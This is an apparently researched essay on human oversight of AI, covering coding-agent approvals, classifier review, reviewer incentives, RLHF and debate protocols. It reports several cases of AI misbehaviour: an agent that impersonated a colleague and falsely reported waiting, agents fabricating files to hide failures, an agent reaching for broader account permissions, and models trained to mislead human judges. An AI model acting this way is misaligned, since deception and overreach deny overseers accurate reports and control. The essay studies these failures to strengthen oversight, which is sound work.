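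Doctors at the Polish centres did 47% of the second period's colonoscopies without AI. This was close to regular manual practice, although it was for a clinical trial and not as a remedy. If their performance really declined, doing almost half the work without AI did not prevent it. That would be surprising if the cause were lack of practice, but less so if the doctors had started to pay less attention. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

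Briefly returning an automated task to people can restore their attention, at least in the laboratory. In a 1996 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people watched an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. Some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. The result supports short, scheduled periods of manual control as a way to maintain alertness within a single experiment, but it doesn't show that they preserve skills for years.

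In experiments, displays that explain what the automation is doing have also improved people's awareness and sometimes their recovery from failure. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) includes an experiment on such displays for air traffic control among its evidence. Many tests of this kind use failures in which the person has information that the system lacks, such as a change of orders or fog on the route. Seeing the system's reasoning then helps the person notice what it has left out. An explanation should help less if the person lacks that information too, or if a faulty sensor also feeds the display wrong data.

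Onnasch and colleagues found no clear benefit from better displays, but their 18 experiments were too few to rule one out. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer interface, confidence and accuracy didn't rise together, so designers should measure accuracy as well as confidence. Bainbridge wanted to change the automation as well as the display. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when a less transparent method would work better.

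## People approving the actions of AI agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, work much faster than their users can read. A session usually starts when a developer types a request, such as letting a web shop's customers reset their passwords by email. The agent reads the existing program and proposes a plan. Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent edits files and runs commands, and in the traditional setting it asks for permission before each edit or command. The developer can approve, refuse, or tell it not to ask about that kind of command again. At the end, the agent shows which lines it changed and reports what it did. The developer oversees the agent throughout, but also wants the job finished.

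### What a careful reviewer would have to read

The amounts below are invented, but not unusual for a medium-sized task:

| Material | Amount | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 800 words | 5 min |
| Permission requests | 40, at 15 seconds each | 10 min |
| Changed code | 600 lines in 12 files, at 400 lines an hour | 90 min |
| Test results and final report | 600 words | 5 min |
| Total | | 110 min |

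If the agent needs half an hour for such a task, it could finish 16 in an eight-hour day, but a conscientious reviewer could check only four. Some of the 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had to reread all the code after every fix because the agent might have changed something else. One round of fixes would add another 90 minutes. The table also leaves out the agent's log and its written reasoning.

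Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has measured how much agent work its own staff oversee. By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour of staff time, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything the agents wrote. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research organisation, and that managing agents grew from 10% to 22% of work. Staff deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code, which is reassuring, but this comparison counts only the faults that somebody noticed.

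Agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. But Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and it should wait while a person thinks. A company that treats all waiting as waste will push its overseers to skim the actions they are asked to approve.

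### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to approval fatigue. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the agent's plans.

These rates alone don't show that anyone was careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, and people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. An experiment in the same article is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The researchers also gave the commands to the company's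 classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic gives enough figures to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For comparison, ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, and refusing prompts at random at that rate would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly are probably also more likely to reach 50 prompts.

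The testers were also a poor backup for the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed. Using both checks would have raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the hit rate would have risen to 90.5%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The article also doesn't give their false alarm rate. Still, their hit rate was only 14%, and it would have to be far higher under realistic conditions for manual approval to be a reliable safeguard. Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier.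 Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

People manually approve fewer of an AI agent's actions as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user).

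Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also calls it "a deliberate shift in oversight strategy" rather than recklessness. The testers' results make this reading more plausible, since users who stop approving every command give up a check that barely worked. Experienced users may be saving their attention for the decisions that need it most. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put much of their effort into the plan so that the later stages would need less supervision. Some had several agents draft the plan and used the differences between the drafts to find gaps.

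The interruption figures are weaker support than they seem. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user had already received enough help. If that 32% applies at every level of experience, corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. The figures also leave out refusals, although a new user who refuses a command has corrected the agent too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

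The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble from crude signs such as an unusually long run. They did set limits beforehand, plan with the agent and review the result. One insisted on reading and approving every line of serious work. More often, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

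1. They judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
2. They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
3. They skimmed the changes for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in an unfamiliar programming language, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

The second shortcut can work well if a person has checked the tests, but it works poorly if the agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. The fourth is the most worrying, because it removes scrutiny where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake by chance. Of the 17 developers interviewed, 12 worked at the researchers' own company, and the interviews date from mid-2025, when the tasks were small. Watching the agent work is more useful on larger tasks, but also more tedious.

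Experienced users are probably right to stop approving every command, but nobody has shown that they catch more errors overall. Some of their habits are hard to see as supervision. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks off. A fair test would insert the same harmful step into an agent's work for new and experienced users, and count how many in each group stop it in time, by any method.

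### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond a tiring afternoon. They extend Bainbridge's account of automation and lost skill to AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has five steps, which differ a lot in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | Evidence |
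|---|---|
| Agents produce more requests and output than users can examine | Direct, from usage data |
| Users respond by skimming and approving | Direct, from the testers and the interviews |
| Over months, users lose skill and critical judgement | Mostly inferred from older automation and other uses of AI |
| Less skilled users catch fewer of the agent's errors | Inferred |
| Training on their approvals produces agents that are harder to oversee | A hypothesis |

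Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two papers are not fully independent. But Anthropic's experiment supports the second step without relying on either paper.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with an AI model show reduced brain connectivity, along with users' reports that their thinking has dulled. Neither measures whether a developer who has supervised agents for a year finds fewer bugs. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant because they followed professionals at work, but their results conflict. Developers are also concerned. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review.

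The slogan is also wrong about the cause. If skills fade, it is probably because people have stopped writing code, and they would stop whether or not they supervised the agent that replaced them. Someone who studies an agent's code closely all day might even learn from it. If overseeing did the damage, overseers would need to do less of it, but if the cause is lack of practice, they need regular work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts and enforced breaks to limit overseeing, as well as exercises without AI.

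The fifth step would be the most serious if it is right. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signs of user approval. When a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, that approval counts as a success in training, and the next version writes more summaries like it, even if nobody intends this. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can already conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file, but they present the full loop only as a possibility. A company could look for this loop by having fresh reviewers recheck a sample of approved work to see whether approval still indicates quality.

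One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The second point is stronger, because a user who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may be badly prepared for its successor.

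### Why better AI makes vigilance dearer

Even an overseer whose skills haven't declined needs an incentive to check an AI's work. Suppose a careful check takes the reviewer 1 unit of effort and always finds an error if there is one, and that errors occur with probability *p*. If the employer pays a reward *R* for each error caught, a check earns *pR* on average, so *R* must be at least 1/*p* for checking to be worth the effort. The reward must be at least 100 if one output in 100 contains an error, and at least 1,000 if one in 1,000 does.

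The employer's average cost per check is still only 1, because it rarely pays a prize. But if one output in 1,000 contains an error, a diligent reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing. Large prizes also tempt people to report errors that aren't there.

Most employers pay wages instead. Suppose the reviewer gets a wage *w* for each output but loses it if an error slips through. Checking yields *w* − 1, and approving unread yields (1 − *p*)*w*, so checking is worthwhile only if *w* is at least 1/*p*. Now the employer pays 1/*p* for every output, including the sound ones. If a missed error costs the firm 500,000, its choices per output are:

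| | One error in 100 | One error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage that keeps the reviewer careful | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm without review | 5,000 | 500 |
| Cheapest choice | Review, at 100 | No review, at 500 |

The firm is better off with the less reliable AI. It would do even better with the more reliable AI and a careful reviewer, since the effort of careful review costs only 1, but the firm would have to pay 1,000 to be sure of getting that effort.

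Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Their full model also covers the firm's decisions about which AI to use and whether people should oversee it. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the results from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as errors become rarer. A rational firm may then limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, even where careful people and good AI together would do best.

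They also find that firms benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If 10 errors are scattered among 1,000 outputs, a reviewer has to check all 1,000, at a wage of 100 per output. If all 10 errors fall within a recognisable group of 100 outputs, the reviewer can check only those, at a wage of 10 per output. The total wage bill falls from 100,000 to 1,000.

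Professional pride and fear of blame also motivate people, so real firms need not pay amounts this large. But the temptation to skip a check grows as errors become rarer, and pride doesn't grow to offset it. One remedy is to plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for measuring attention. If errors were planted in 1% of outputs, the necessary wage at one real error in 1,000 would fall from 1,000 to about 91, provided the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones. The employer could also measure what share of the planted errors each reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

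### Asking less often

Approval fatigue and the strain of staying vigilant are both reasons to ask people fewer questions, each more likely to matter. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for permission only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. If one of those eight was the only dangerous action in the 1,000, each request would have a 1 in 8 chance of being about it, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the agent asked before every action.

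A short list of actions should therefore always need a person's approval. The rules in Anthropic's account of auto mode are a reasonable start. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Anthropic has since made some of the rules stricter. The classifier now never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

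Lists cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result. People therefore also need to check the work at sensible points. In *Hedwig*'s survey, 11 of 21 users preferred check-ins at key milestones. The planning stage is an obvious point for a check, since users often reject plans and changing a plan takes less work than changing code.

Checking everything can also discourage people without making the work safer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops were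 small and measured experience, not accuracy, but participants arrived at the same targeted checking that Bastani and Cachon recommend.

### Evidence the agent didn't write

A well-timed request still fails if the overseer's only information comes from the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An overseer who read only those reports would have believed that Turner had been asked and had not answered. The chat records showed what had happened.

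The same study examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its dating of the mistake was compatible with the human labels in most of the runs that people also labelled. The results support showing overseers the evidence itself, such as a command's real effect or a test the agent didn't write.

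Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse. People may need the same protection. An approval screen could first show what a command will change, and show the agent's reason only on request.

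### Automated first review

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

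| | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 93% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% |

The second stage cut false alarms among the 10,000 ordinary actions from 850 to 40, but let through more of the dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Later tests with the safety company Apollo Research used synthetic attacks and led to changes that cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

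In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the agent was about to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so asking them could help most in these cases. A question like "Did you want to erase the shared history?" is also easier for them to understand than a raw command.

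After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so requests are rare and something is probably wrong when one arrives. The drawback, which Bainbridge identified, is that the person will know little about the situation. Automated review is clearly better than the approvals people actually give, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who examines every action.

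### Limits and stops

Limited permissions protect users even when nobody is paying attention. An agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, can't leak data if it has no connection to the outside. One Anthropic agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full control of the account. A classifier stopped it, but the attempt would have failed anyway if the agent's own account couldn't grant that role.

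Limits on what an agent can reach take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability and many tasks need network access. Users also loosen them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode sets these broad rules aside. Organisations could also have someone other than the hurried user decide what an agent can reach.

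A central system for stopping agents helps when one gets past the other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to interrupt most long tasks, and one order can reach an agent whose user is asleep or in a meeting. But somebody has to give the order first. If a 45-minute run followed the typical pattern in the failures Wang and colleagues studied, the mistake would come after about 8 minutes and the visible failure about 30 minutes after that. Noticing the mistake earlier would save far more time than stopping the agent faster after the order.

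Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In many of the others, the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee their agents and can intervene in what they do. These measures would be most useful if they included the time from an agent's first harmful action to the order to stop it, and the share of stopped jobs whose effects staff could reverse.

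## People judging AI answers they cannot check themselves

An overseer who lacks the time or expertise to check an AI system's answer can read it carefully and still misjudge whether it is right. Such misjudgements do more harm when developers train a model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training rewards the model for producing more of it.

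*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this problem systematic human error. Its causes include preconceptions, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Random errors that differ between raters matter less, because a majority vote removes many of them. If three raters each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

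Training a model can also lower a reviewer's hit rate even when the reviewer doesn't change. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which the reviewer catches 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which the reviewer catches 20%, for an overall hit rate of 76%. If training on the reviewer's ratings removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 28 errors remain and the hit rate falls to 40%. The model has still improved, because the reviewer now misses about 17 errors instead of 24. The danger is that training could instead turn obvious errors into subtle ones, which the reviewer misses more often.

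### What makes an error hard to catch

This can happen without anyone intending it, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge the output of small models before and after training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The model argued for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

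| Task and training reward | Hit rate before → after | Judges' error rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

Judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after training, although it was correct barely more often. In the first setting, they did worse than a coin toss.

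The programming result is the most directly relevant to complexity. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, which resembled the checks people had used in a pilot study. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Judges struggled to follow them and relied on their own tests instead, which the faulty programs often passed. This is an unintended form of strategic complexity. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazy.

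Models rewarded for answers that were actually correct misled people far less, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself. But the models were very small by today's standards, and judges given more than a few minutes might have caught more errors.

Few experiments vary how hard an error is to see while keeping the judges and the task the same. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close to doing this. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points, 41% of those off by three and 29% of those off by two, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI's rating was wrong (21% of cases) than when it was right (17%). The experiment varied the size of the error rather than the number of parts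 to consider, so it supports only the narrower claim that reviewers miss more errors as the errors get subtler.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

Scalable oversight aims to replace a judgement that people can't make with smaller ones that they can. Suppose an AI system submits a large change to a program and says it is correct. A reviewer could get help in three ways:

- **Critique.** A second AI system looks for flaws and reports, for example, that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The reviewer checks that report instead of the whole change.
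- **Decomposition.** An AI system splits the claim that the change is correct into smaller claims, such as that each function works and that the functions fit together. It keeps splitting until a person can judge each piece.
- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue about whether the change is correct, and each reply narrows the dispute until a person can settle it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how such a debate might go:

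1. The reviewing AI says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding AI traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewing AI picks one step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and says that the library behaves differently.
4. The coding AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewing AI replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
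6. A person looks up the version number and declares a winner.

The person has checked one fact without reading the program. If each exchange halved the code in dispute, a debate could narrow 600 lines to a single line in ten exchanges.

Critique only helps with flaws that the critic finds and reports honestly. Decomposition can fail even when people judge every piece correctly, because someone still has to combine the pieces and may do so wrongly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that pieces of evidence often share assumptions, so one faulty measurement could make ten safety tests misleading. Debate relies on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is and on the judge recognising it.

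### How well people judge debates

Researchers have tested debate with human judges for several years, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a passage. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, but the debaters could quote from it. The study compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

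Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge 121 claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose them so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Both studies used AI advisers and recorded what people thought beforehand:

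| Experiment | One adviser, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | 50% → 74% | 50% → 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advisers | 50% → 80% | 50% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The 50% in the top two rows is what judges would score by guessing. The AI debaters of 2023 did poorly partly because they quoted the story less than half as much as human debaters did. Akbir Khan and colleagues later found that debates between stronger models helped judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But in Wen's experiments, a more convincing model made judges less accurate. The results probably differ because Khan's debaters faced an opponent who could expose a bad argument.

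These studies make debate look better than a single adviser partly because the adviser is wrong so often. In Rahman's data, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better adviser, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would have reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% if they had accepted everything it said.

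Debate had a clearer advantage in how well people knew when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so with one adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

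The improvement in Carro's experiment is statistically significant, but it starts from an artificially low level, and 58% is not far above guessing. With about 100 people per condition, the nine-point difference between the final results for debate and for one adviser could be due to chance. Small groups did better, improving from 46% to 65% accuracy when each group's answer was a vote weighted by confidence, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model weaker than the debaters, got 85% of such questions right before any debate and 79% after one, though that drop could be due to chance.

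### Arguments with no findable flaw

Those debates were short, and in a long argument the debaters as well as the judge can miss a flaw. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, a report on experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contained a fatal error that nobody could locate.

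Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them is vastly harder. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that the number has no factors picks some value *X* and argues:

1. The number has no factor below *X*.
2. The number has no factor above *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ranges, and the honest debater still can't identify a false statement.

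For ordinary questions, a dishonest debater can choose a supporting claim that would almost certainly be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the claim is true and adds another. After enough rounds, some of the claims are probably false, but even the debater may not know which.

A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument learns almost nothing about whether it is sound. Suppose an argument about a program has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If it is flawed, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If all 20 are correct, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.5%. The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long either, because sound ones can be just as long. Buyers of mortgage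 securities could have a similar problem, since a seller can arrange bad loans in a pattern that no practical search will find.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't need to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into a few subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
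3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.
5. The prover earns more the further off the estimates are, but only if it was right about the direction.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Any subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next split, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw. In the programming example, the coding AI would have to supply enough tests to make its change credible even if the estimator doubted each test a little.

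The mathematical guarantee holds only if an honest prover knows the answers to its own subclaims, a person judges the last claim correctly, and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* chance, for some small number *ρ*.

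For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. But if one false subclaim is enough to ruin the argument, *ρ* equals the number of subclaims, and the method saves no work over checking everything. Even when *ρ* is 4, the reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With *d* levels it is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), which is 1/4,096 for five levels, and training has to detect a signal that small.

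To be safe, the protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct. This is sensible, but it is a serious drawback if Barnes and Christiano are right that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are short or robust enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct an error in their main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*. Instead of becoming truthful, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. But they had only about a billion parameters, and a larger AI system stood in for the human judge, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models or people. UK AISI has called for tests with human participants, which could show whether people judge the final claims as reliably as the theorem assumes. According to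 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the method's success also depends on good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Combining human and AI judgements

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to keep human judges even when an AI judge is more accurate. People remain the authority on what they value, and an AI judge might one day sabotage the ratings. The researchers also tested whether adding human judgments to the AI's could still improve accuracy. Hundreds of online workers and an AI system with web search each judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of its confidence.

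| Who judges | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 where the AI was least sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging those 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotes | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Sentences that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, but less so. People therefore improved the overall result while judging only 15% of the sentences. The final row probably overstates the benefit of the AI's help, because those ratings came later, when many of the workers already had practice. In a third round, people who had practice but no help from the AI brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

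Comparing types of help within a single round shows more clearly which ones work. On the 280 hard sentences, search results and quotes raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when the AI was wrong. Once people had more practice, the quotes no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

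Jain also led a larger study, reported by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers by AI systems. In one condition, people saw three answers suggested by an AI model, in random order, with a short reason for each. Scaled to 1,000 items, the results were:

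| | People right, unaided | People right, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer is wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| The AI's answer is right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

With the AI's suggestions, total accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected 44% fewer of the AI's errors. A second form of help, in which the AI split the task and left the uncertain parts to people, raised total accuracy by two points but also reduced corrections. For an overseer, the drop in corrections matters more than total accuracy, because agreeing with an AI that is already right adds no safety. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with suggestions and to 85% with the split task.

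On two of the datasets, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They would have done better choosing at random, so the wrong suggestions must have been more convincing. Google DeepMind had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the AI every time.

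Shi and colleagues caution that they did not run a controlled comparison of aided and unaided people. They also tested methods for choosing between the human and AI answers after the fact. A perfect chooser would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the AI alone, but on average their methods did slightly worse than the better of the two sources. Jain's earlier success therefore depended on the AI's confidence being a good indication of when it was wrong.

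### Can AI help cancel the added complexity?

AI can simplify a reviewer's work as well as complicate it, which is the best argument against pessimism about human oversight. A person who can't review a whole program can still check a single fact, such as a version number. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases in which the defendant had not responded. An assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages made them faster and raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while their confidence hardly changed.

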